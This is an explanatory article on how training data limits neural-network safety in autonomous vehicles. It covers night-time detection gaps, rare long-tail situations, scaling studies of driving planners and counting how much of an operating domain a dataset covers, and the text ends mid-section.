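# How training data limits the safety of neural networks in autonomous vehicles

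## How a driving network gets its behaviour from data

An autonomous vehicle drives without a human at the controls under a set range of conditions. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) record its surroundings, and software turns their signals into steering, braking and acceleration. Much of this software now consists of deep neural networks, which are mathematical functions with many layers and a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. A network's behaviour comes from examples rather than from rules written by engineers. The engineers collect inputs with the right output for each, and a computer adjusts the parameters until the network's outputs come close to the right ones. How the vehicle behaves on the road therefore depends heavily on which examples the engineers had and how well those examples represent the driving it will later do.

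### What the networks do

Driving software commonly has three stages. Perception turns sensor signals into a description of the scene, such as the edges of the lane or a box around each pedestrian. Prediction estimates what other road users will do over the next few seconds. Planning chooses the vehicle's own path. A neural network can perform any one of these stages. An end-to-end system is instead trained as a whole to turn sensor input into a planned path, with few or no hand-designed interfaces.

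Each training example has a label, the answer the network should give, and the source of the label differs by stage. Human annotators usually label images for a pedestrian detector by drawing a box around each person. For prediction, the label comes from the recording, which shows whether the pedestrian crossed a few seconds later. For a planner or end-to-end system that imitates human driving, the label is the path the human driver followed.

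A pedestrian detector may have to work at night even though most of its labelled images show streets by day. The shortage of night-time data also matters for predicting what pedestrians will do. *NightSteps* (2026), a thesis on predicting whether a pedestrian will cross, notes that earlier predictors performed well but had learned from daytime footage. It is uncertain whether they work after dark, since shadows and motion blur can hide a person's posture and walking direction.

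### Fitting by average loss

Write *x* for an input, such as a camera image, *y* for its label, and *f*<sub>θ</sub> for the network with parameters θ. A loss function ℓ turns the difference between the network's output and the label into a number, which grows as the output gets worse. Training looks for the parameters that make the average loss over *n* examples as small as possible:

$$\hat{R}(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

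This average is the empirical risk, and the procedure is empirical risk minimisation. The computer works in small steps. It runs a batch of examples through the network, computes the loss, calculates for each parameter which direction of change would reduce that loss, moves every parameter slightly that way, and repeats. What the engineers actually want to be small is a different quantity, the expected loss over everything the vehicle will meet:

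$$R(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\ell\big(f_\theta(x),\,y\big)\big]$$

Here *P* is the distribution of situations on the road, meaning which situations occur and how often. Nobody knows *P*, so the training examples stand in for it.

Safety engineers usually use "risk" to mean how often people are exposed to a danger multiplied by how severe the harm would be. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) points out that a standard loss function gives every example the same weight. Training accounts for exposure through how often each situation appears in the data, but it does not account for severity unless engineers add weights or change the mix of examples. *Mitigating Illumination-Induced Domain Shift in Night-Time Pedestrian Detection for Intelligent Vehicles* (George, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) gives the default loss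 of YOLO11, a general-purpose object detector, as a sum of three terms, for the position of the box, the class of the object and the fine placement of the box's edges, with weights of 7.5, 0.5 and 1.5. None of these terms measures how dangerous it would be to miss a particular person.

### Three sets and one assumption

Engineers divide their data into three parts. They fit the network's parameters on the training set, choose between versions of the network on the validation set, and estimate the final performance on the test set, which they should not use for any earlier decision. This estimate depends on the assumption that all the examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). Examples are independent if they are not statistically related to one another, unlike neighbouring frames of one video. Such relationships between training and test examples are one form of data leakage.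 Examples are identically distributed if they all come from the same distribution, which must be *P* for the test result to hold on the road.

A detector trained mostly on daytime images breaks the second half of the assumption. George and colleagues measured the effect on two detectors of different design, Pedestron and YOLO26, both trained on the daytime part of EuroCity Persons, a dataset of 47,300 street images from 31 European cities. They tested both on the dataset's daytime and night-time validation images. They reported the log-average miss rate, which is the share of pedestrians missed, averaged over nine detector settings that range from one false alarm per hundred images to one per image. On the "Reasonable" cases, which leave out the smallest and most hidden pedestrians, both detectors had a miss rate of 4% by day. At night the rate was 11% for Pedestron and 10% for YOLO26. *How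 Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) compared vehicle detection in clear weather, fog, rain and at night, and found that detections were least stable at night.

A single test score can hide such a gap. Suppose a detector misses 4 of every 100 pedestrians by day and 11 of every 100 at night. On a test set where 5% of the pedestrians appear at night, it misses 4.35% overall. If a taxi service encounters half its pedestrians at night, the same detector misses 7.5% of them overall.

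### From the open world to a finite sample

Tracing how the world becomes a dataset helps explain why the data differ from the road. Abrecht and colleagues, who work at the supplier Bosch, separate the distribution of conditions, as humans describe them, from the distribution of sensor data, such as pixels. Statisticians make a further distinction, which applies to both distributions, between a whole population and a sample from it. Starting with the world itself, these distinctions give four layers: the open world, the human description, the sensor data and the finite sample.

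The open world includes everything a vehicle might encounter, and it changes. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of electric scooters, which the creators of many detection datasets did not foresee. A detector trained on those datasets would generally classify a scooter rider as a pedestrian.

Engineers narrow this world down to an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the driving system is designed to work, such as roads, places, weather, light and traffic. An ODD might be "city streets, day and night, dry or in light rain". This description leaves out any detail that nobody thought to name. "Night" covers a bright shopping street and an unlit lane, a person in a dark coat against wet asphalt, and a person in front of oncoming headlights. More detailed lists help up to a point. *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions* (2023)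 describes a database that splits environmental conditions into weather and illumination, weather into rain, snow and fog, and each of these by intensity. But at the level of pixels the possible combinations are practically infinite, and Abrecht and colleagues conclude that an ODD can only be a coarse description. They would use it to decide where and when to record, and rely on varied real-world recording to capture the details that nobody specified.

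Sensors then turn the scene into numbers, and two cameras in the same street produce different numbers. A pedestrian whom a human driver could make out may leave only a few dark, noisy pixels in the image, and labelling cannot restore detail the camera did not capture. This may partly explain why extra night data did not close the whole gap between day and night for George and colleagues. After further training on all 4,000 real night-time training images, both detectors still missed 7% of the "Reasonable" cases at night, against 4% by day. The smaller number of night images could also account for the difference.

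The last factor is the sample, the recordings that a team actually has. A larger sample reduces the error from situations missed by chance, but it does not remove systematic error. If the recording cars only go out during office hours, collecting ten times as many images will only add more images of daytime. The test set usually comes from the same recordings as the training set, so it tends to have the same gaps, and a good score on it does not show that the data has no gaps.

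### Coverage, representativeness and quality

People often call a dataset "good" without saying in which respect. Coverage is the share of the listed conditions in the ODD, or of their combinations, that the dataset contains. Representativeness is how closely its frequencies match those the vehicle will meet. Data quality concerns the records themselves: whether recordings, labels and metadata are correct, complete, traceable and free of tampering. A dataset can have any one of these without the other two. Imagine a service whose ODD lists five conditions, and three datasets for its pedestrian detector:

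| Condition | Share of the service's driving | Balanced set, careless labels | 1,000 random images, careless labels | Daytime set, checked labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day, dry | 60% | 20% | 60% | 100% |
| Day, rain | 10% | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| Night, dry | 25% | 20% | 25% | 0% |
| Night, rain | 4.9% | 20% | 5% | 0% |
| Night, fog | 0.1% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| What it has | | Coverage | Representativeness | Quality |

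The balanced set contains every condition, but in the wrong proportions, and its annotators overlooked many pedestrians. The random set matches the service's driving almost exactly but has no image of fog at night. Chance can easily produce such a gap, since 1,000 independent draws miss a condition with a 0.1% share about 37% of the time (0.999<sup>1000</sup> ≈ 0.37). The daytime set has flawless labels, but the detector learns nothing about darkness from it.

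These properties can also conflict. A team that adds examples of night-time fog until the detector handles it well makes the training set less representative, and may be right to do so. A test set with the same mixture would give a misleading estimate of average performance on the road, unless the team reweighted the results to match real frequencies.

### From a gap in the data to a hazard

A kind of image missing from the training data does no harm by itself, and the car industry has a standard model for how such a weakness becomes dangerous. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) covers faults such as failed components and programming errors in ISO 26262. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2022), better known as ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise without any such fault. It lists causes that include failure to perceive the environment correctly and lack of robustness to varied conditions,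 which it notes are especially important for machine learning.

In the model, a triggering condition (a specific circumstance on the road) activates a functional insufficiency (a weakness in the fault-free system). The affected part of the system then gives a wrong output, which may lead to hazardous behaviour by the vehicle. *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (2024) lists a missed object, a "ghost" object that is not there, and a wrongly predicted path as examples of wrong outputs. The weakness need not involve a neural network. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) gives the example of a cruise control system whose radar has too narrow a field of view for bends. Every component works as designed, but when a slower car is ahead on a curve, the system brakes too late and hits it.

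For the night-time detector, the triggering condition might be a person in dark clothes stepping onto an unlit road. The functional insufficiency is the network's weak response to dark figures on a dark background. The wrong output is a missing box around the person, and the hazardous behaviour is the vehicle keeping its speed. Abrecht and colleagues place the shortage of night images before this chain, as a source of the insufficiency.

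Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger (2020), in *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems*, stress that not every network error causes the whole system to fail. If the camera misses a pedestrian, the lidar may still detect them, or the pedestrian may stay on the pavement. Tracing a wrong output back to its cause is harder, because a missed pedestrian can have several explanations. If the training set held too few night images, the remedy is to record more. If annotators overlooked people in the dark, someone has to correct the labels. If the camera cannot resolve the figure, the vehicle needs a different sensor.

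### Data as a partial specification

In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) explain that a functional insufficiency under ISO 21448 can be either a technical limitation or a gap in the specification. It is often hard to tell which one a trained network has.

Ordinary software starts from a written requirement, for instance that the vehicle must brake if it would otherwise reach an obstacle within two seconds. A reviewer can compare the code with this requirement, and a tester can derive test cases from it. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, ask what the equivalent requirement would be for recognising a pedestrian. They argue there is evidence that rules capture such human categories only in part, and that examples have to supply the rest. This is why developers use machine learning, but it also leaves safety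 engineers without a written requirement to check the result against. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) calls the training data an "implicit specification" for perception, and adds that it is not mathematically precise.

Salay and Czarnecki do not accept a training set as an adequate substitute for a specification, because it gives the right answer only for the cases it contains, while a written rule applies to an unlimited number. They also estimated how many of the verification and testing methods recommended by ISO 26262 remain usable when the specification or the model's interpretability is missing, weighting each method by the strength of its recommendation. With an interpretable model but no specification, about half the methods in each group remained usable. With a specification but a model that nobody could interpret, 97% of the testing methods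 remained usable, but only 26% of the verification methods. A deep network for perception usually lacks both the specification and the interpretability.

Engineers can still write part of the specification in words, as requirements on the data. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) proposed that they specify the datasets carefully and then verify the collected data against that specification. In *What's Really Different with AI?*, Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) work through a case in which a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars. In their safety analysis, they find that the description of the environment omitted hidden areas that could contain people. They therefore require the training data to contain labelled hidden areas. The newer standard ISO/PAS 8800 provides for this kind of dataset requirement. They also argue that machine learning is not to blame for the omission, which came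 before any choice of technology and would have carried over to hand-written software too.

Practice lags behind these proposals. *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues, 2023), an interview study, found that practitioners struggle to specify perception in advance and to write specifications for data and annotations. *Automotive Perception Software Development* (2023) links failures of the finished software to missing data specifications and undocumented assumptions in projects that span several companies.

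Even complete data requirements would leave much of a network's behaviour undetermined. Abrecht and colleagues warn that two networks can perform equally well by their loss functions and yet have quite different weaknesses. Two detectors that George and colleagues tested, both trained on daytime data, show something similar. On partly hidden pedestrians, YOLO26 had a slightly lower miss rate than Pedestron by day (22% against 24%) but a clearly higher one at night (36% against 31%).

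## Why rare situations are learned badly

A team whose detector is weak after dark can record more night driving, but it cannot do the same for a mattress on the motorway or a police officer waving traffic through a red light. Driving has a long tail of such situations. Each kind is rare, but vehicles regularly meet one or another of them, and more hours of recording add examples only slowly. Bernhard (2024), in *Adaptive scenario selection for simulative testing of perception functions in automated driving*, notes that recorded data may become repetitive over time, while dangerous scenes and extreme weather remain rare.

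Networks learn rare situations badly for three reasons. Some types never occur in the training data. Those that do occur have little effect on the average loss that training minimises. And a network can handle common situations using cues that fail in rare ones.

### Types that the data do not contain

Suppose a team sorts its recorded scenes into types, such as "cyclist passing a parked bus in the rain". It cannot list the types it has never seen, but it can estimate how often it will meet one. The method is Good–Turing estimation, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. If *f*<sub>1</sub> is the number of types that occur exactly once among *n* scenes, then

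$$P(\text{next scene is of a new type})\approx\frac{f_1}{n}$$

The reason is that a scene removed at random from the collection stands in for the next scene on the road. Its type is missing from the remaining scenes if that scene was the only one of its type, which is true of *f*<sub>1</sub> of the *n* scenes.

If 400 types of situation each appear exactly once in 1,000,000 scenes, the estimated chance that the next scene is of an unseen type is 400 / 1,000,000, or one in 2,500. At one scene every ten seconds, a vehicle meets an unseen type about every seven hours, and a fleet of 1,000 vehicles meets one about every 25 seconds. The estimate gives the total probability of all the unseen types but not their number, which could be a few hundred or a few hundred thousand.

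The calculation assumes that the scenes are independent and come from the same distribution as future driving. Scenes from a video are not independent. If a lorry carrying a boat stays ahead of the recording car for a minute, it appears in six consecutive scenes. Its type then no longer counts as seen once, although the car met it only once, so the estimate is too low. *Just Wing It* (2024) shows that for sequences which tend to stay in the same state, this error can persist however long the sequence becomes. Counting separate encounters instead of scenes reduces the error. The second assumption fails when the service moves to another city, and changing the counting method does not correct for that.

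The result also depends on how finely the team divides its types. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) extended Good–Turing estimation from types with no examples to types with too few, and tried the idea on wearable motion sensors and hospital records. The sensor data consisted of 1,533 short recordings of two people doing 14 activities. When the same recordings were also divided by the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement, the 14 types became 44 and then 78, and the share of activity in types with too few examples rose. With a still finer division, about 95% fell into types with fewer than five examples. A driving team comparing two datasets this way therefore has to use the same list of types for both.

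A new type is not always dangerous. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of an unfamiliar road sign that requires the vehicle to stop. If the network mistakes it for another sign with the same requirement, the vehicle still stops. The Good–Turing figure estimates how often a network encounters types it has no examples of, but it doesn't measure how well the network handles them.

### What an average hides

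Rare types that do occur in the data face a different problem. Let *B* be the share of cases that are rare. Overall accuracy is then

$$\text{Acc}=(1-B)\,\text{Acc}_{\text{common}}+B\,\text{Acc}_{\text{rare}}$$

Pal and colleagues use this formula to separate well-covered cases from thinly covered ones. Suppose 0.1% of cases are rare and a network gets 99% of the common cases right. Its overall accuracy is 99.0% if it does equally well on the rare cases, and 98.9% if it gets all of them wrong. A team could easily mistake this 0.1 percentage point difference for chance variation between two training runs.

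Rare examples also have little influence early in training, when they supply about 0.1% of the signal that adjusts the network's parameters. Their share grows as the network learns the common cases, because more of the remaining errors are on rare ones. But a large network may then memorise its few rare examples, which lowers the training loss without helping with new cases of the same type. Engineers can give rare examples more weight or show them more often, but they first have to know which examples matter.

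Average error can mislead a design decision by hiding improvements in rare manoeuvres. In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025) at the chip company NVIDIA trained a network to turn camera images into a path for the next three seconds. Their driving data was 91.8% lane keeping, 5.2% turns and 3% lane changes. Adding left and right cameras to a single front camera left the overall error about the same, but in a test with 512 hours of training data, it reduced the error on lane changes and turns by 4–5%.

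A low average error does not guarantee safer paths. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, tested three planners on 151 difficult scenes from a Waymo dataset of rare situations. For each scene, human annotators compared the planner's path with an expert driver's and judged whether the planner had introduced a new threat, using a list of 32 that ranged from collision risks to poor driving quality. The planner Poutine had the lowest average error, 2.44 metres over five seconds, but it added a threat in 65% of the scenes. RAP had the highest error, 2.62 metres, and added a threat in 51%.

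About a third of Poutine's paths had a driving-quality problem, while 17% carried a collision threat (9% for RAP), so the percentages above do not mean that the planners would crash in half of all difficult scenes. The judgements also depended on who made them. Three researchers from the project agreed with one another in 79% of scenes, and outside annotators were less consistent. The planners differed little in average error, but choosing the one with the lowest error would have meant choosing the one with the most collision threats.

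### Cues that work only in common situations

A shortcut is a cue that accompanies the right answer in the training data without being the reason for it. Most recorded driving is straight ahead at a steady speed, so continuing the same way is usually right. *VLGA* (2026), which proposes a planner that combines images, language and geometry, describes this effect on nuScenes, a widely used driving dataset, where extending the car's current motion gives a path close to the human driver's without any understanding of the scene. A network that receives the car's speed as an input can learn to rely on this shortcut, which keeps its average loss low but fails when a child runs into the road.

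In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for shortcuts in planners trained on the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of recorded traffic. One planner had learned by imitating recorded drivers and another by trial and error in a simulator (reinforcement learning). The researchers removed other vehicles at random from 10,000 test scenes. When all the other vehicles were gone, the planners left the road more often and made less progress towards their destination, even though an empty road should be easier to drive. They had apparently learned to rely on other cars being present. Jeon and colleagues suggest that this happened because the dataset favours scenes with several vehicles. Performance fell less in planners trained on more scenes, so additional data weakened this shortcut.

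More training data did less to help the planners recognise danger. The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read from a network's internal values where it predicted nearby vehicles would be. Planners trained on more scenes got better at disregarding distant vehicles but still did not single out approaching ones. The signal for the area around the planner's own car became strong only in the last second before a collision, too late to avoid it.

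Jeon and colleagues then changed the network's internal predictions about other vehicles and watched whether the planned path changed. The path changed in 36 of 59 cases for the imitating planner and in 37 of 58 for the other planner. Late predictions are therefore a plausible cause of the collisions, but the evidence is indirect because the probes show a plan inside the network and the researchers did not test the altered plans by driving them.

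### Koopman's heavy-tail argument

The safety researcher Philip Koopman argues that responding to the long tail with a "drive/fail/fix" process may never achieve an acceptable level of safety. In this process, engineers drive until something goes wrong, fix the cause and drive on. In slides for a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) compared two imaginary vehicles. Each meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles, and its developers test it for a billion miles.

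Suppose two autonomous vehicles are each tested for 1 billion miles, and each meets a surprise about once every 1 million miles. The first faces 100 kinds of surprise, each of which occurs about once in 100 million miles. Its developers see every kind about ten times and, with luck, fix them all. The second faces 100,000 kinds, each of which occurs about once in 100 billion miles, so its developers see only about 1% of them. Fixing all of those raises the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to only 1.01 million. The second vehicle faces a heavy-tailed distribution, in which very rare events together make up a large part of the risk.

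Developers can use Good–Turing estimation to find out which of the two vehicles theirs resembles. The method estimates the chance that the next surprise will be of a new kind from the share of past surprises that were the only one of their kind. Each vehicle meets about 1,000 surprises in a billion miles. For the first, almost none of these is the only one of its kind. For the second, about 990 are, so the next surprise has a 99% chance of being new. Koopman invented these numbers, and the slides have a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" as a description of the real world. A developer's own incident records could help show whether real surprises follow such a distribution, provided that engineers agree on what counts as the same kind of surprise.

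*Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman's summary of the argument, concludes that vehicles must handle novelty robustly and detect when they face a surprise. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) applies the argument to ISO 21448, under which engineers repeatedly look for triggering conditions and deal with those they find. If the tail is heavy, discovering enough of the unknown hazards may cost too much, even when all the evidence about known hazards is favourable.

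The argument depends on how many kinds of surprise each fix removes. In Koopman's example, each fix removes only one. If it also dealt with a thousand related kinds, the 100,000 kinds would behave more like 100, and the second vehicle would be in much the same position as the first. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* accepts that engineers can help by generalising from events they have seen to whole classes of unusual situations. Supporters of end-to-end learning expect a network trained on enough varied driving to generalise in this way by itself.

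### Can a network handle types it has never seen?

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) argues for large-scale learning on the grounds that end-to-end systems trained on millions of hours of driving respond appropriately to unusual pedestrian behaviour, construction zones, emergency vehicles and bad weather, although nobody programmed these responses. But millions of hours of driving include many construction zones, so a network that handles them well may have learned from examples of the same type. To test whether it can handle an unseen type of situation, researchers have to keep that type out of the training data.

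Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, divided recordings of human driving into 23 types of situation. They withheld two types, steering around an obstacle at motorway speed and waiting in a queue to turn, and trained networks on the other 21. With 50,000 training examples, the planned paths were further from the human drivers' paths in the withheld types than in similar types the network had trained on. The difference shrank quickly with 700,000 and then 2 million examples. The network eventually did better on the motorway obstacles than on some types it had trained on.

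This experiment is evidence against the assumption that every type needs its own fix, but only for new combinations of familiar elements. The training data included both high-speed driving and slow manoeuvres around obstacles, and the network combined them. The experiment does not show how the network would respond to a kind of road user that was entirely absent from the data. It also measured distance from the human path, not collisions.

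In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman asks whether a child in a yellow raincoat and red boots, surrounded by reflected red lights, is an edge case for a robotaxi. If the results of Zheng and colleagues carry over to perception, that depends on whether the training data covered children, bright rainwear and wet reflections separately. Koopman's argument is stronger for surprising situations that include something absent from the training data.

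### What happens as datasets grow

Several teams, including those of Naumann, Zheng and Jeon, have measured how performance changes with the amount of data, using two kinds of test. In an open-loop test, the network plans a path for a recorded scene, and researchers measure how far the path is from the one the human driver took. In a closed-loop test, the network drives in a simulator, so its actions affect what it meets next. In the largest study, *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) from the robotaxi company Waymo trained 84 networks of different sizes to predict the movements of all road users and then adapted some of them to plan.

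| Study | Largest dataset | Fitted relationship | Closed-loop result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | 4 million examples (30,000 hours) | Average error ∝ data<sup>−0.188</sup> | Safety score rises quickly, then slows between 200,000 and 700,000 examples |
| Naumann and colleagues | 8,192 hours | Error above a fixed floor ∝ data<sup>−0.396</sup> | No improvement beyond 256 hours |
| Baniodeh and colleagues | 447,000 hours | Best network size ∝ compute<sup>0.63</sup>, best data size ∝ compute<sup>0.44</sup> | Failures keep falling as compute grows |
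| Jeon and colleagues, imitating planner | About 80,000 nine-second scenes (200 hours) | Curved power law | Gains flatten after about 20,000 scenes |

The exponents measure different things. Zheng and colleagues' exponent of −0.188 means that doubling the data reduces the average error by about 12%, and halving the error takes about 40 times as much data. Naumann and colleagues' curve looks steeper, but it applies only to the error above a floor that more data would not remove. They put this floor at 54% of the error that remained after 16 hours of training data. Waymo's exponents describe how to divide extra computing power between a larger network and more data, not how fast the error falls.

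Close to the floor, further progress takes far more driving data. Naumann and colleagues estimated that their network would need about 4,000 more hours of driving to reduce its error by 1%, 29,000 hours for 3% and 273,000 hours for 5%. These figures may be too low, since earlier versions of the estimate were optimistic. One fit predicted that 4,793 hours would be enough to reach an error that took 8,192. The floor also depends on the size of the network. When the researchers replaced its image-processing part with one about twice as large, it reached the same error with about 3,000 hours. Baniodeh and colleagues also needed a floor to fit their results, but they could not tell whether it came from the unpredictability of traffic or from the limits of their data and of the scene descriptions that their networks received.

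#### Closed-loop driving

Closed-loop performance does not reliably improve as fast as open-loop error falls. In the simulator, the network built by Naumann and colleagues drove about 1 km between failures once it had 256 hours of training data. More data did not extend this distance, although the open-loop error kept falling. One likely reason, according to the researchers, is that a small steering error moves the car into a position that human drivers rarely get into. Recordings of ordinary driving therefore contain few examples of how to recover, and adding more recordings adds few more examples.

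Zheng and colleagues found that navigation and efficiency scores rose steadily with more data, while gains in safety and comfort slowed after an initial rise. Compliance with traffic rules improved unevenly. They point out that no term in the training loss represents the traffic rules, so the network has to infer them from the recorded paths.

Waymo's results are more encouraging. Baniodeh and colleagues found that closed-loop failures kept falling as they increased network size, data and compute together, on scenarios selected to be interesting and varied. The contrast could arise because Waymo's networks received a processed description of the scene, while those of Naumann and colleagues had to interpret simulated images after training on real ones. Naumann and colleagues also tested only two motorway scenarios, and Zheng and colleagues tested 100 reconstructed scenes, so their results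 may not hold more widely. Waymo's failure count includes both collisions the vehicle causes and runs in which it gets much further or much less far than the human driver did, so a falling total does not show how fast collisions fall. Baniodeh and colleagues also caution that their range of compute was too narrow to establish a power law for closed-loop driving.

#### Rare cases

Waymo's closed-loop result is a single count over all scenarios, so it cannot show whether rare ones improve as fast as common ones. According to the curves Naumann and colleagues fitted to each manoeuvre, the error fell by about 42% for lane keeping as training data grew from 16 to 8,192 hours, but by only about 32% for lane changes. The last doubling, however, reduced both errors by about 2.5%, and the error for turns by 3.5%. With the full dataset, the error at the end of the planned path was 0.88 metres for lane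 keeping, 1.54 for lane changes and 1.73 for turns. The error thus remained much larger for less common manoeuvres, although they are also harder to predict. Even a manoeuvre that makes up 3% of all driving is far more common than most situations in the long tail.

For types that engineers can name, it is much more efficient to add the right data than to add data of every kind. Zheng and colleagues chose two types on which their network did badly, both involving side roads, and increased their share of the training set while keeping its total size at 2 million examples:

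| Type | Examples of this type | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Lane change involving a side road | 4,972 | 0.788 |
| | 7,218 | 0.711 |
| | 21,836 | 0.529 |
| Joining a main road from a side road | 643 | 0.786 |
| | 1,485 | 0.653 |
| | 2,569 | 0.593 |

For the second type, adding 1,926 examples reduced the error by about a quarter. According to the team's power law, the whole dataset would have to grow to about four and a half times its size, or by some 7 million examples, to reduce the average error by a quarter. The experiment also shows that a shortage of examples caused much of the error, because the researchers changed only the mix of training data.

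In *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*, Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026) divided their data into groups and estimated how much each group would improve each measure of driving. They then added data from the groups with the largest expected gains. The resulting planner scored better on compliance with driving rules than planners trained on data selected in other ways, while using up to 80% less data. *OpenLongTail* (2026) generated multi-camera training scenes from ordinary videos and found that these scenes helped most when the source videos resembled the rare situations the planner had to handle.

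A team can choose data this way only if it knows which situations to target. The method makes known weaknesses easier to fix, and experiments like the one with the withheld types suggest that some of the benefit will extend to new combinations. Koopman's concern about hazards nobody has thought of remains, and none of these scaling studies measured how often such hazards occur.

### Measured gaps between people, conditions and places

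Networks also perform worse for some people, conditions and places. Scarce training data is an obvious possible cause, but these cases are often also harder to see, which makes the effect of the data hard to isolate. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors on four datasets, with labels for each pedestrian's gender, age and skin tone. The detectors showed a significant bias against children. They also showed significant gender bias at night, which the study connects with women's safety after dark. Overall, they detected people with light and dark skin about equally well.

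Detectors may miss children more often than adults because street images contain few children, in which case more training examples could help. But children are also smaller, so at the same distance they cover fewer pixels and a parked car hides more of their bodies. To separate these explanations, researchers could compare children with adults who appear equally tall in the image, or add images of children to the training set and see whether the gap closes. Darkness alone cannot explain the gender gap at night, because it reduces contrast for men and women alike, but differences in clothing, height or the number of training examples might. The result for skin tone is an overall figure, which can hide a difference under particular conditions. A follow-up, *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025), looks at detection by pose and by how much of the person is hidden.

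The evidence is clearer for the gap between daytime and night-time performance. George and colleagues narrowed this gap by adding night-time training images, so a shortage of those images caused at least part of it.

The case that detectors do worse on scooter riders and wheelchair users rests more on reasoning than on measurement. Abrecht and colleagues expect detectors to mistake scooter riders for pedestrians, but they give no error rate. They also warn more generally that a detector may be less accurate on rare variants of a familiar class. Wheelchair users are a likely example, since a seated person is lower than a standing one and has a different outline. A shortage of examples may cause such a gap, and it also makes the gap hard to detect. A detector that misses 30% of wheelchair users still has a 17% chance of finding all of them in a test set that contains only five (0.7<sup>5</sup>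 ≈ 0.17).

Bad weather obscures the scene and is also rare in most recordings. Combinations of uncommon conditions are rarer still, as the dataset that Naumann and colleagues designed to match real driving illustrates. About 9% of its 8,192 hours come from night-time, 5% from roads with snow or ice and 4% from rural roads. If these conditions occurred independently, the dataset would include about 37 hours of snow or ice at night, with only an hour and a half of that on rural roads. The conditions are probably related, since rural roads may have more snow, but the team would have to count the hours that combine them to know. Poor performance in those hours could come from the shortage of examples, poor visibility or both, and separating the two causes would require an experiment that changes one at a time.

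Similar caution applies to new places. Naumann and colleagues took their training and test data from separate geographical areas, mostly in Europe and North America, so all their error figures come from streets absent from the training data. Their network can evidently plan on unfamiliar streets, but they did not report its error on familiar ones, so we can't tell how much accuracy it lost. They also kept the mix of road types, light and weather similar in the training and test data, whereas a move to another country may change all of these, along with road signs and driving habits. To measure how such a move affects accuracy, a team would have to leave a whole country out of the training data and compare the error there with the error on new streets in the remaining countries.

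## Measuring how much of the operating domain a dataset covers

A team may know how many hours of night driving and how many hours of snow it has recorded, but not how many hours of snow at night. To find out, engineers list the attributes of the operational design domain (ODD), give each a fixed set of values, and tag every scene with one value per attribute. They count how often each value and combination of values occurs, collect scenes for the missing combinations, and count again.

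### From a list to a count

Engineers can take the attributes for describing a driving ODD from ISO 34503 and the British specification PAS 1883. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) refers to both but works in the opposite direction, from data to a description of the operating conditions. *Towards Safer Cities* (2026) sorts scenarios using a six-layer model: roads, roadside structures, temporary changes such as roadworks, moving objects, weather and light, and digital information. Engineers compare the resulting list with existing datasets, then choose places and weather for new recordings. The paper's example is a heavy lorry and a tram in the same city. Their ODDs overlap, so the most useful scenes to record next are those that matter for both.

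Recording trips cost money, and one trip can fill several gaps in a dataset. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes filling these gaps as a series of decisions about where to drive next, with the aim of covering as many required conditions as possible in the fewest kilometres. A drive past a school on a rainy winter evening might add children, darkness and wet roads together.

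Suppose a team developing a detector for pedestrians and other vulnerable road users writes this short list:

| Attribute | Values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | Clear, rain, fog, snow | 4 |
| Light | Day, dusk, night | 3 |
| Road type | Residential street, main road, junction, roundabout | 4 |
| Road user | Adult, child, cyclist, wheelchair user, scooter rider | 5 |
| Distance | Near, medium, far | 3 |
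| Occlusion | Fully visible, half hidden, mostly hidden | 3 |

The list has 22 values and 4 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 3 × 3 = 2,160 full combinations. Every further attribute multiplies this total, so teams usually count smaller combinations. A dataset has full *t*-way coverage if, for every choice of *t* attributes, each combination of their values occurs in at least one scene. If attribute *i* has *v<sub>i</sub>* values, the number of combinations to cover is

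$$C_t=\sum_{i_1<\dots<i_t} v_{i_1}v_{i_2}\cdots v_{i_t}$$

For this list, *C*<sub>2</sub> is 200 pairs and *C*<sub>3</sub> is 962 triples. One scene contains 15 pairs, because there are 15 ways to choose two of its six attributes.

Covering every pair does not guarantee any particular triple. These three scenes contain "night and child", "night and half hidden" and "child and half hidden", but none of them shows a half-hidden child at night:

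| Light | Road user | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|
| Night | Child | Fully visible |
| Night | Adult | Half hidden |
| Day | Child | Half hidden |

A far larger dataset can have the same gap. If the team recorded every full combination except the 48 that show a half-hidden child at night, the dataset would cover all 200 pairs, 961 of the 962 triples and 97.8% of the full combinations.

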